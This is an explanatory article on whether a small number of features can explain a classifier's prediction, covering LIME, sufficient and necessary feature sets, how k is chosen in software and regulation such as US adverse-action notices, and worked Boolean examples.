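# Explaining a classifier's prediction with a small number of features: the claim and the evidence

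## What it means for a few features to explain a prediction

A classifier is a model that takes an input, such as a photograph, an email or a patient's test results, and gives a probability to each of several classes. Most accurate classifiers are too large for anyone to follow the whole computation. Researchers in explainable AI have therefore built post-hoc explanation methods, which leave the classifier unchanged and look for the reason behind a particular prediction after it is made. These methods usually produce a short list of features, such as five patches of an image, ten words of a text or four facts about a loan applicant. The list rests on the claim that a small number, k, of the input's d features is enough to explain the prediction. Whether the claim holds depends a good deal on what "enough" means, and people who work on these methods use the word in several different senses.

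The features on such a list are interpretable units, which are parts of the input that a person can recognise. They are rarely the numbers that the classifier computes with. An image network, for example, computes with three colour values for every pixel, and a list of those would be unreadable. The interpretable units are words in a text, columns in a table, or segments of an image (also called superpixels), which are connected patches of similar pixels.

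Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, one of the best-known methods of this kind, in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They tried it on a photograph to which Google's Inception network gave a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". LIME greyed out many combinations of the photograph's segments, recorded how the probabilities changed, and kept ten segments for each class. The guitar was acoustic, and the segments kept for "electric guitar" suggested that the fretboard caused the mistake. Greying out a segment is one form of masking, which means replacing units with a stand-in value to see how the output changes. LIME uses these changes to compute an attribution score for each unit. The size of the score gives the unit's importance, and its sign shows whether the unit counts for or against the class.

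In a text example, a model that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but the words with the highest scores in one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which belong to the message header and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class.

Any statement about what a classifier predicts "without" a feature depends on an assumption about what replaces it. In *What to Expect of Classifiers?*, Khosravi, Liang and colleagues (2019) studied the common practice of filling in a missing feature with its mean. For logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, this can give a different answer from averaging the prediction over the feature's possible values. Suppose the missing feature makes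 the total either 1 or 5, with equal chances. Filling in the mean gives a total of 3 and a probability of 0.95. The two possible totals give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.99, which average 0.86.

### Two arguments for a short list

One argument for keeping k small is that it makes the explanation easier to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to comprehend it, even if they can see every weight. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) cites psychological research that puts the limit at four or five interacting variables. It adds that the number of values each feature can take also matters, because k features with c possible values each have c^k configurations. Five yes/no features have 32 configurations, while five features with ten values each have 100,000.

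The other argument is that a classifier may use thousands of features across all its inputs and still depend on very few of them near any one input. The clearest example is a decision tree, which may have thousands of branches but tests only the features on the one path that an input follows. LIME relies on a looser version of this idea. It aims for an explanation that matches the classifier's behaviour near one input, and Ribeiro and colleagues point out that features that matter there may not matter globally, and vice versa.

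People often argue both that explanations should be short, because readers can hold only four or five variables in mind, and that a few features are enough to explain a prediction. The first argument is no evidence for the second, because a reader's memory has no bearing on how the classifier works. For example, suppose a classifier looks at 101 yes/no features and outputs the majority answer, and its input has 101 yeses. Fixing five of them at yes and tossing a coin for each of the rest produces a yes majority about 70% of the time, compared with 50% when none are fixed. Guaranteeing a yes majority requires fixing 51.

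The limit on the number of features is usually a setting of the method, so a short explanation does not by itself show that a few features are enough to explain the prediction. In *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) look for the set of at most k features that gives the highest expected prediction when the other features vary as they do in the data. They explain that they cap the size of the set because a size threshold is easy to choose. A search of this form always returns a set of features. With k = 5, it returns five features for the majority classifier, and they look just like five features from a decision tree. Only the accompanying score distinguishes the two cases, and readers are not always shown it.

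An experiment in the LIME paper shows that LIME can find a short list of the features a model used when such a list exists. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regression models and decision trees on product reviews, limiting each model to at most ten features for any review. They then used LIME to pick ten features per review, and it recovered more than 90% of the features the models used. Because the limit was built in, the experiment doesn't show how often classifiers trained without it depend on only a few features near a given input.

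Work on strict guarantees gives some reason to doubt that a few features are enough. Wang and colleagues note that an explanation often has to include many of the features to make an outcome certain. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) likewise starts from the observation that explanations with a guarantee often exceed human cognitive limits. Without a guarantee, a model might need far fewer features to be right most of the time. That number may still be more than a reader can keep in mind, and only measurement can show whether it is for a given classifier.

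### Three things "suffices" can mean

When a method returns k units, the claim that they suffice may be about a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the classifier near one input. LIME's surrogate is a weighted sum of k terms, which suffice if the sum comes close to the classifier's output on masked versions of the input. The surrogate's fidelity is how close it comes. Fidelity can be poor at any k if the units are unsuitable. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a prediction that cannot be explained by which image segments are present or absent.

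The claim may instead be that the k units are enough to preserve the prediction when everything else is masked or free to vary. This claim is about the classifier itself and involves no surrogate. The weakest version fills the other units with one stand-in value and checks the output once. A stronger version lets them vary according to some distribution and requires either the same class with high probability or an average output close to the original. The strongest requires the same class whatever values the other units take.

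A third meaning is that the k units let a person understand the classifier, or at least predict what it will do. Computation on the classifier alone can't establish whether they do, because that depends on what people conclude from the list. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg called on language-processing researchers to separate the criteria that an interpretation should satisfy. They concentrated on faithfulness, which concerns the explanation and the model rather than the reader. Short explanations seem to need the same separation, since a list can succeed in one sense and fail in the others.

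If a few features explain a prediction by being enough to preserve it, a strict requirement is that every input containing them gets the same label. This is a particular problem for text. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of "great", which gets a positive label on its own, although "not great" contains it and is negative. The paper distinguishes this requirement from deletion sufficiency, a weaker one under which the label only has to stay the same when parts of the original input outside the selection are removed.

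The stronger requirement can be impossible to meet. If an input is contained in a larger input with a different label, no set of its features suffices, not even all of them. Weinbauer and colleagues found such inputs in nine of ten datasets of molecules, proteins and text. These inputs made up 21% of the entries in SST-2, a collection of film-review phrases labelled by sentiment, partly because the collection includes fragments of its own longer sentences.

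The weaker requirement can always be met, but meeting it sometimes gives the reader no information. For example, deleting nodes or links from a network without loops never creates a loop, so any part of the network, even a single node, passes the deletion test for the class "has no loops".

For inputs of fixed size, such as tables or images of one resolution, no complete input can be part of another. A sufficient set therefore always exists, because the whole input is one. How small a sufficient set can be remains open for such inputs.

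### Sufficient, necessary, minimal, smallest

A set of units is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when all other units are masked or allowed to vary. It is minimal if removing any one unit would make it insufficient, and smallest if no other sufficient set has fewer units. Every smallest set is minimal, but a minimal set may not be smallest. For example, a classifier might output 1 whenever x1 is 1 or x2 and x3 are both 1. When all three are 1, {x1} and {x2, x3} are both minimal, but only {x1} is smallest. Finding a minimal set of twelve words therefore does not rule out a sufficient set with fewer words.

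In most of this literature, a set of features is necessary if removing or changing it changes the prediction. This differs from a necessary condition in logic, without which the result never occurs, because the set is necessary only for one input, and other inputs may reach the same class without it. The criteria also vary between papers. *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (2023) defines a necessary reason as a minimal part of the input that will flip the decision if changed in the right way. In *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024), a set is necessary if averaging over its possible values brings the output close to the model's baseline, the average prediction with nothing known about the input.

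*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proved that minimal sufficient sets and minimal prediction-changing sets determine each other, provided that a "sufficient" set guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. Each minimal sufficient set contains at least one feature from every minimal prediction-changing set, and removing any feature from it would break this property. The same is true with the two kinds of set swapped.

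The paper's running example also shows how easy it is to miss a second explanation. A small decision tree predicts that a user skips long posts, reads short posts that start a new thread, and reads short follow-ups only if the author is known. For a short post in a new thread by a known author, the tree predicts "reads", and the paper gives {short, new thread} as the only minimal sufficient set, "by inspection". But {short, known author} is another, because the tree predicts "reads" for a short post by a known author whether or not the thread is new. If specialists can miss the second explanation in a tree with three tests, a user who sees one list from a large network is unlikely to guess that there are others.

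### A worked example with five features

Let a classifier have five features, each 0 or 1, and let it compute

f = (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4).

The feature x5 does not affect the output. The input to explain has all five features equal to 1, so the output is 1. Masking a feature means setting it to 0.

| Features set to 0 | x1 AND x2 | x3 AND x4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
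| x1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x1, x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x3, x4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x1, x3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The set {x1, x2} is sufficient in the strongest sense, because when both features are 1, the output is 1 whatever the other three features are. The same is true of {x3, x4}. Both sets are minimal, and no smaller set is sufficient. Removing either pair alone doesn't change the output, because the other pair is still sufficient. Flipping the output requires removing one feature from each pair, which gives four minimal necessary sets, as the theorem of Ignatiev and colleagues requires: {x1, x3}, {x1, x4}, {x2, x3} and {x2, x4}.

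It is therefore true that two features suffice for this prediction, but it is misleading to say that x1 and x2 "drive the output", since the output would be the same without them. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) quantifies this difference by measuring sufficiency as the probability of the output given the features, and necessity as the probability of the features given the output. If all 32 possible inputs are equally likely, the pair {x1, x2} scores 1 on sufficiency but only 4/7 on necessity, because three of every seven inputs with output 1 do not contain the pair.

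If masking sets removed features to zero, a list needs three features, for instance {x1, x2, x3}, to preserve the output when only those features are kept and eliminate it when they are removed. If a coin toss replaces each removed feature instead, removing x1, x2 and x3 leaves an average output of 5/8, above the baseline of 7/16. The output falls to the baseline only when all four active features are removed, so the list now needs four features for the same classifier and input.

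Scores for single features miss the structure if they measure only the effect of changing one feature at a time. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures the necessity of a feature by how often changing it alone changes the output. In this example, changing one feature alone never changes the output, so x1 gets the same score as the idle x5. The same problem occurs with real models. In the LIME tests, a rival procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees than on logistic regression, because changing a single feature in a tree often had no effect on the prediction.

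The example also shows that the three meanings of "suffices" differ. A two-term weighted sum fitted to all 32 inputs, with each input counted equally, does equally well with any two of the four active features, because each feature accounts for one seventh of the variation in the output. The pair {x1, x3} is therefore as good a surrogate as {x1, x2}, although x1 and x3 alone, with the rest at 0, give an output of 0. Either surrogate leaves five sevenths of the variation unexplained. A person who sees only the list "x1, x2" and is asked what happens when x1 changes to 0 will most naturally answer that the output flips, when in fact it stays the same.

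One remedy is to give all the sufficient sets. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) defines the complete reason for a decision as the disjunction of all its sufficient reasons, which for this input is "x1 and x2, or x3 and x4". From this, a reader can work out every row of the table. The complete reason is short with five features, but *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) acknowledges that for larger classifiers it can be too complex for people to interpret, in which case someone must choose which sufficient sets to leave out.

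## Choosing k and where the usual numbers come from

People who run an explanation method usually have to choose how many features to list before they see any results. Published lists tend to have four, five, six or ten. Most of these numbers are not based on measurements of how many features readers can use or how many it takes to preserve the classifier's prediction.

### LIME's ten and six

In its general form, LIME picks the surrogate g that minimises

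L(f, g) + Ω(g),

where L is the surrogate's error in imitating the classifier f near the input, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. If the penalty grew with each feature, a feature would appear on the list only if it reduced the error by enough to pay for itself. Ribeiro and colleagues used a cruder penalty, which is zero for up to k features and infinite for more than k. With k = 10, the tenth feature is free, and no improvement in the fit can justify an eleventh. Adding a term to a least-squares sum never worsens its fit to the samples, so nothing in the formula favours a list shorter than k either.

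The paper sets k to ten in its simulations and in the guitar example. In a test where people chose the better of two text classifiers, k was six, and each participant saw explanations of six documents, or up to 36 words per classifier. In another test, where people marked words that a classifier should stop using, k was ten and each participant saw explanations of ten documents. The paper mentions that k could be as large as the user can handle, or could differ from one input to the next, but leaves other values to future work.

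In each test with people, everyone saw lists of the same maximum length, so the results can't show whether six words work better than three or twenty. Other researchers have since run experiments that vary the length. The simulation used models limited to ten features, and k matched that limit. With k = 5, LIME could have recovered at most half of the features whenever a model used ten.

### Defaults in software

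LIME's Python package returns ten features for a text or a table row unless the user sets another number. DIANNA, a library that wraps LIME, has the same default for text. ferret, another Python library, instead sets the number of features to the number of tokens in the text (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), so every token gets a score and the user decides how many to keep.

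According to Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty (2025) in the package's manual, *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, the R version has no default, so the user must supply the number of features. In their examples, they ask for two of the four columns in a dataset of flowers, two words of a sentence and ten segments of an image.

In the R package, the choice of k also affects how the software selects features. Up to k = 6, the default procedure adds one feature at a time, according to how much each improves a regression. Above six, it fits a single regression to all the features and keeps those with the largest weights. A list of seven features may therefore leave out some of the features in the list of six. Another option selects features with a decision tree and accepts only powers of two, so a user who wanted five features would have to settle for four or eight.

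For images, the usual number is five. *What does LIME really see in images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) explains that LIME by default fits a weight to every segment, about 100 in all, and then highlights the segments with the largest positive weights, "usually five". The number five is therefore a choice about display. The surrogate still includes the other 95 or so segments, so its fidelity score also covers segments the user never sees.

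Other tools display images differently. The R package splits an image into 50 segments by default and shows those with a weight of at least 0.02, so the number shown varies. In VisuaLIME, a Python reimplementation, the user must choose either a number of segments or a share of the image to cover. A share is comparable across images, whereas five segments out of 50 cover about twice as much of a picture as five out of 100.

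Displaying a fixed number of segments can leave out necessary ones. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed an artificial classifier that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shape runs through eight segments, and masking any of them darkens the part of the shape inside it. All eight are then necessary for an output of 1, and together they are sufficient. The right k is therefore eight, but the usual display would show at most five.

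The user could not tell this from the scores, either. The formula that Garreau and Mardaoui derive for the simplest case, where all masked images count equally, gives each of the eight segments a score of about 0.008. That is below the R package's threshold, so the package would hide all eight. Such small scores are also hard to estimate, because LIME masks each segment half the time, and only about four of its default 1,000 masked images would leave all eight segments visible. With so few positive cases, irrelevant segments could reach the top five by chance.

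### The appeal to human memory

Papers on explanation often defend a small k by pointing to the limits of human memory. The classic reference is *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), in which the psychologist George Miller reviewed two kinds of experiment. In one, people heard a tone or tasted a salt solution and had to say which of several it was. They started to make mistakes with more than about six pitches or four levels of saltiness. In the other, people heard a series of digits, letters or words and could repeat about seven of them in order.

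Miller suspected that the similarity between the two limits was a coincidence. He also stressed that memory span depends more on the number of chunks (familiar groups) than on the number of individual items. For example, an experimenter who had trained himself to regroup binary digits could repeat about 40 of them.

Nelson Cowan lowered the estimate in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001). He concentrated on experiments that made it hard for people to rehearse or group the items, and concluded that most adults can hold three to five chunks.

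In both papers, people had to remember items they could no longer see, whereas someone reading a written explanation can look again at a reason they have forgotten. The limit would matter more for a doctor who hears the reasons read out while examining a patient.

Even where the limit applies, it is a limit on chunks, and the number of chunks depends on the reader. In the newsgroup example, "Posting", "Host" and "Re" are three features, but anyone who recognises them as parts of a message header can remember them as one chunk. Five image segments that make up a dog's head are probably also one chunk. A limit of four chunks could therefore allow fifteen features, or only four if the features are unrelated.

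*How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), by Graeme Halford and colleagues, tested a task closer to reading an explanation. Participants interpreted graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of each variable depends on the values of the others. Their accuracy dropped when the number of variables rose from three to four, and was no better than chance with five. This agrees with the limit of four or five interacting variables that *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* cites.

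This is better evidence for short explanations than the memory studies are, but only for some kinds of explanation. LIME's surrogate is a sum, so a reader can understand each of ten weights separately, without working out a ten-way interaction. Some interactions are also easy to grasp. The shape detector's rule involves eight segments, but it is simply that all eight must be bright. How many features a person can follow depends on how the features combine, and a single value of k does not account for that.

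### How people select causes

Another argument for short lists comes from how people explain everyday events. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Tim Miller reviewed more than 250 papers from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He found that people rarely give all the causes of an event and usually pick one or two. They favour unusual causes over normal ones, so they blame a fire on a faulty wire and don't mention the oxygen in the room. They also favour deliberate actions over natural events.

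The features people pick to explain a prediction depend on the contrast they have in mind. Tim Miller gives the example of a classifier that labels a picture "spider". If someone asks why it didn't choose "beetle", it is enough to answer that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, even though other features may also matter to the classifier.

The review also covers evidence that people like simple explanations. Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall told participants about a woman who had gained weight and felt tired and nauseous. Participants preferred pregnancy, which accounts for all three symptoms, to a combination of three separate causes.

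These studies measured what people say and what they like to hear. They support giving a person one or two reasons, but they don't show that one or two reasons are enough to produce the outcome. The oxygen was as necessary for the fire as the wire was. A speaker can leave out the oxygen because the listener already knows about it, but people reading a list of image segments don't have that kind of background knowledge about the network. A list of the k largest weights also differs from the selection Tim Miller describes, because it ignores what is unusual and which alternative the reader has in mind.

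### The four reasons in a credit denial

US lenders had to explain credit refusals long before LIME. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to specific reasons. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the notices giving these reasons are meant to make lending decisions transparent and help protect applicants against discrimination.

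The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through Regulation B. Its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no required number of reasons but advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". It gives no further rationale and cites no study of applicants or credit models. Bankers Compliance's *Adverse Action Notices* reports still occasionally finding lenders that mistake four for a legal maximum.

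The advice can conflict with another part of the same commentary, under which a lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. If there were six principal reasons, a notice that gave only four would break this rule. One reason is enough if, for example, a lender automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy on record. The lender must then give the bankruptcy as the reason, and no other fact about the applicant could have changed the result.

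One of several methods the CFPB accepts for choosing the reasons is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who just passed, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. This is closer to everyday explanation than a list of the largest weights, because it answers the question "why was I refused when those people were accepted?" But it doesn't test whether the reported factors account for the refusal. Suppose a scorecard adds up ten factors, and an applicant is five points below that average on each. The total shortfall is 50 points, so an applicant who raised any four reported factors to the average would still be 30 points behind.

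Applicants may receive a second short list, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires lenders that used a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. Those factors explain the score, and according to the CFPB's commentary, disclosing them does not satisfy the lender's duty to explain the refusal.

Recent changes in credit regulation have not changed the advice about four reasons. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars about these notices that the agency withdrew on May 12, 2025, one on decisions by complex algorithms and one on sample forms. The commentary still requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored or considered.

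In April 2026 the CFPB also finalised amendments to Regulation B, which took effect on July 21. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported that the agency would stop using disparate impact, the statistical analysis of discriminatory lending practices. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) also lists a narrower ban on discouraging applicants and new conditions for special-purpose credit programs, but no change to the number of reasons.

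Colorado has chosen a very different kind of disclosure. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), from January 1, 2027 banks will have to show customers all the data that an AI system used to deny them a loan, and give them a way to correct mistakes. A complete record does not tell applicants which facts mattered most, but it lets them find errors in items that a list of four reasons would leave out. The right length for a disclosure therefore depends partly on what the person is supposed to do with it.

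### Three ways to set k

Someone producing an explanation can fix k in advance, search for the smallest k that passes a stated test, or show how the result changes as k grows. The table compares two artificial classifiers, each on an input where the output is 1. The first is the majority vote described earlier, with all 101 features set to yes. The second is the shape detector, with its shape spread over eight segments. For each k, the method keeps the best k units and independently changes or masks each of the others with probability 1/2. The percentages give the chance that the output stays 1.

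| k | Majority of 101 features | Shape in eight segments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 70% | 12.5% |
| 8 | 80% | 100% |
| 10 | 85% | 100% |
| 13 | 92% | 100% |
| 16 | 96% | 100% |
| 21 | 99% | 100% |
| 51 | 100% | 100% |

Fixing k in advance requires the least computation because it takes only one search. It also produces lists of equal length, which fit on a form and are easy to compare. But the length of the list then carries no information about the classifier.

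The length of an explanation can be measured by searching for the smallest k that passes a test. One of the rival procedures in the LIME tests worked somewhat like this, removing one word at a time until the prediction changed or it had removed ten words. The resulting k depends on the test. For the majority vote, a requirement of 90% gives k = 13, 95% gives 16, 99% gives 21 and a guarantee gives 51. The shape detector needs eight features under all four requirements. Choosing the threshold is about as arbitrary as choosing k, but a reader who knows the threshold knows what the list achieves.

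The search can require a lot of computation. An image with 50 segments has more than two million sets of five. Adding the best segment one step at a time requires only 240 checks to reach five, but it can miss the smallest set. For example, if masked segments always stay dark, the shape detector outputs 0 until all eight of its segments are visible, so the early steps provide no basis for choosing which segment to add. The resulting set may also be too large to read, especially if the test is strict.

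Showing the whole curve avoids having to choose k or a threshold. It distinguishes a classifier that depends on a few features from one that gains a little from each additional feature, which a single list or score can't do. Researchers use such curves to compare explanation methods by keeping or removing features. Drawing one requires running the search at many values of k, and researchers still have to decide how to mask the other features and what counts as success. The curve also takes more work to interpret. An auditor may want it, but someone who has just been refused a loan probably wants to know what to fix.

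An easier compromise is to fix k and print a score next to the list. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested giving users an estimate of how faithful the surrogate is, which LIME can compute from the masked samples it already has. A tool could report sufficiency in the same way. With k = 5, it would print 70% next to the list for the majority vote and 12.5% next to the list for the shape detector, so users would at least know not to rely on the shape detector's five segments.

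## Dividing the input and fitting k weights

Setting k to five fixes the length of an explanation, but its content depends on how the method divides the input into units and calculates a weight for each one. For example, cutting a photograph into 50 segments gives the method different segments to choose from than cutting it into 200. LIME's procedure is simple enough to work through by hand on a small example, which helps to show what the weights measure.

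### LIME step by step

To explain one prediction, LIME goes through six steps:

1. Divide the input into d units, such as words or segments.
2. Create many masked versions of the input. For each version z, a row of d zeros and ones, z', records which units are still there.
3. Run the classifier f on every version and record the probability of the class in question.
4. Give each version a proximity weight, π(z), which is larger for versions closer to the original.
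5. Select k units with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero.
6. Fit the weights of those k units again by least squares.

The surrogate, g(z'), adds up the weights of the units that a version keeps. LIME looks for the weights that minimise

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z'))²

over all the masked versions, with at most k of the d weights different from zero. The proximity weight is

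π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where D is the distance between the version and the original input x, and σ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for texts and ordinary straight-line distance for images.

Finding the exact minimum would require a separate regression for every possible set of k units, so LIME uses Lasso as a shortcut. Lasso adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. When the penalty is large, all the weights are zero. As the penalty falls, units enter the regression, usually one at a time, until LIME has k of them. The penalty also shrinks the weights of the selected units, so LIME refits those weights without the penalty.

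By default, the image software keeps every segment in the surrogate, so it skips the selection step. It uses ridge regression, which penalises squared weights. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that with 1,000 masked images and about 100 segments, this penalty is too small to matter, so they analyse the result as plain weighted least squares.

They also describe how the software samples and weights the masked images, which makes LIME less local than its name suggests. The software masks each segment with probability 1/2, so about 96% of the sampled versions of a 100-segment image have between 40 and 60 segments masked. With the default settings, those versions get proximity weights between 0.34 and 0.67, compared with 1 for the original. Versions with only a few masked segments practically never occur. The sampling scheme in the LIME paper instead draws the number of units to keep at random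 first, so lightly masked versions are as common as heavily masked ones.

### Fitting the five-feature example

The earlier example had the classifier

f = (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4),

with a fifth feature, x5, that has no effect. Suppose LIME masks features by setting them to 0, all 32 combinations are equally common, and all of them count equally in the regression. The output is 1 for 14 of the 32 combinations, so its mean is 7/16 and its variance is 7/16 × 9/16 = 63/256.

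Because the features vary independently, the least-squares weight of x1 is the average output when x1 is 1 minus the average output when it is 0. When x1 is 1, the output is 0 only if x2 is 0 and x3 and x4 are not both 1, which has probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, so the average output is 5/8. When x1 is 0, the output is 1 only if x3 and x4 are both 1, so the average is 1/4. The weight is 5/8 − 1/4 = 3/8. By symmetry, x2, x3 and x4 have the same weight, and x5 has a weight of zero.

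A feature that is 1 half the time has a variance of 1/4. Multiplying it by a weight of 3/8 gives a term with a variance of

(3/8)² × 1/4 = 9/256,

which is 9/63, or one seventh, of the variance of the output. The contributions of independent features add up. The best surrogate with two features therefore explains 2/7 of the variance (29%), and the best one with four features explains 4/7 (57%). Adding x5 doesn't help, so no weighted sum of single features can do better than 4/7.

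The other 3/7 comes from interactions, because the effect of x1 depends on the values of x2, x3 and x4. The table compares the classifier with the four-feature surrogate and with the two-feature surrogate that uses x1 and x2.

| Features left at 1 | Classifier | Four-feature surrogate | Surrogate with x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1 | 1.19 | 0.81 |
| x1, x2 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| x3, x4 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
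| x1, x3 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| none | 0 | −0.31 | 0.06 |

The four-feature surrogate's value depends only on how many active features are left, so it gives the same value to {x1, x2}, which preserves the output, and {x1, x3}, which does not. More samples would give more precise estimates of its weights but wouldn't change this.

Since the four active features have the same true weight, random variation in the masked samples decides which two the explanation includes when k = 2. Four of the six possible pairs do not preserve the output when everything else is 0.

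A short, fairly accurate surrogate exists, but its terms are combinations of features. One term is 1 when x1 and x2 are both 1, and the other is 1 when x3 and x4 are both 1. The average output is 1 when the first term is 1 and 1/4 when it is 0, so the term's weight is 3/4. Its variance is 3/16, so it contributes (3/4)² × 3/16 = 27/256 to the output's variance. The two terms together explain 54/63, or 6/7, of the variance, three times as much as the best two single features.

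Counting nearby versions more heavily doesn't help in this example, even though LIME's surrogate only has to be accurate near the input. With the image software's default proximity weights, the four-feature surrogate explains 54% of the weighted variance, slightly less than before, because the classifier's output doesn't change when only one feature is masked. If σ were so small that only the original and the five versions with one feature masked counted, every feature would get a weight of zero, including the four that matter.

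### What Garreau and Mardaoui proved

LIME masks segments at random, so two runs on the same image can produce different weights. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the weights converge to fixed values as the number of masked images grows, and derived a formula for those values. Differences between runs with the same segments and settings are therefore a sign of too few masked images.

The theorem is much less useful for deciding how many samples to take. Its bound grows with d⁷ and with exp(4/ν²), where ν is the software's version of the σ above and is 0.25 by default. For 100 segments, the product of these two factors alone is about 10^42. The authors acknowledge that the bound is poor when there are many segments or ν is small. In practice, LIME needs far fewer samples. In their tests on handwritten digits, 1,000 masked images gave weights close to the formula's predictions.

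They also proved that LIME's weights are linear in the model. If a classifier's output is the sum of two functions, its LIME explanation is the sum of their explanations, apart from sampling noise and the small ridge penalty. This is reassuring for models that sum many parts.

For a classifier that is itself a weighted sum of pixels, they found that a segment's weight is

Σ λ_u (ξ_u − ξ̄_u),

where the sum covers the pixels u in the segment, λ_u is the classifier's coefficient for a pixel, ξ_u is the pixel's value and ξ̄_u is the value that replaces it during masking. If the replacement is black, which has the value 0, each segment gets exactly what it contributes to the output.

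By default, the software replaces a masked segment with its average colour. If a segment is a single flat colour, such as a patch of clear blue sky, masking it changes nothing, so the formula gives it a weight of zero even if the classifier relies on it heavily. Segmentation algorithms group similar pixels, so nearly flat segments are common, and they become more common as segments get smaller.

Garreau and Mardaoui also checked how far these results for linear models carry over to neural networks. They made a linear approximation of each network by averaging its gradients between the original image and the fully masked one, then compared the approximation's top five segments with LIME's. They measured overlap as the number of segments on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For a network with one hidden layer, the overlap was 0.99. For InceptionV3, a much deeper network trained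 on ordinary photographs, it was 0.35, which corresponds to sharing two or three segments out of five. A random list would score about 0.05. For a deep network, then, the choice of linear approximation affects which five segments a user gets, though the comparison doesn't show which list is better.

### What LIME's recall test measured

The main evidence that LIME finds the right features is the test, described earlier, on models that used at most ten features per review. The reviews came from two collections of 2,000, one about books and one about DVDs. Ribeiro and colleagues trained the models on 1,600 reviews from each collection and explained the predictions for the other 400, using 15,000 masked versions per explanation.

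Because these models are easy to read, the authors knew exactly which words each prediction used. They measured recall, the share of those words that appeared among LIME's ten. Average recall was above 90% for both the logistic regression models and the decision trees on both collections. A rival method, which approximated the whole classifier at once and picked the ten words with the largest gradients, had much lower recall. The authors think this was because a classifier with so many features is hard to approximate everywhere.

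Every model in the test was designed to use only a few features, so the test measured whether LIME can find a short list of features, not whether ordinary models rely on so few. If a model used 200 words of a review, a list of ten words could have a recall of at most 5%, even if LIME worked perfectly.

Recall is also a lenient measure. If a model used four words, a list with those four and six irrelevant ones would score 100%. Recall doesn't depend on the size or sign of the weights, so a surrogate could find all the right words and still predict badly how removing them would change the model's output.

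Another simulation in the paper used ordinary classifiers, including nearest neighbours, support vector machines and a random forest of 1,000 trees. Ribeiro and colleagues randomly labelled 25% of the features "untrustworthy" and checked whether removing them changed the classifier's prediction. They then tried to predict the result from LIME's explanation alone, by removing any untrustworthy features among its ten and checking whether the surrogate's prediction changed. LIME's explanations predicted the result significantly better than those of the three rival methods, for all the classifiers and both collections.

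This is more relevant to the claim that a few features are enough, because nobody had limited these models to ten features. It is still a fairly easy test. The surrogate only had to get the predicted class right after one kind of removal, and the comparison was with other explanation methods rather than a fixed standard of accuracy.

### How the division changes the answer

The division into units can change whether the units in an explanation are necessary or sufficient, even when the classifier and the input stay the same. Suppose that in the five-feature example LIME could only mask features in pairs. If the pairs are {x1, x2} and {x3, x4}, the output is 1 when at least one pair is present, so each pair is sufficient but not necessary. If the pairs are {x1, x3} and {x2, x4}, the output is 1 only when both are present, so each pair is necessary but not sufficient. Yet in both cases LIME's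 regression gives every pair a weight of 1/2 and explains 2/3 of the variance. Only the constant term differs, at 1/4 in the first case and −1/4 in the second. A user who sees only two units with equal weights can't tell whether one of them would have been enough.

The shape detector from the previous section shows what happens as segments get smaller. It outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright. For the table, we assume that masking any segment darkens the part of the shape inside it and that all masked images count equally.

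| Segments that contain part of the shape | Weight of each | Variance that they explain together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.125 | 27% |
| 8 | 0.008 | 3% |

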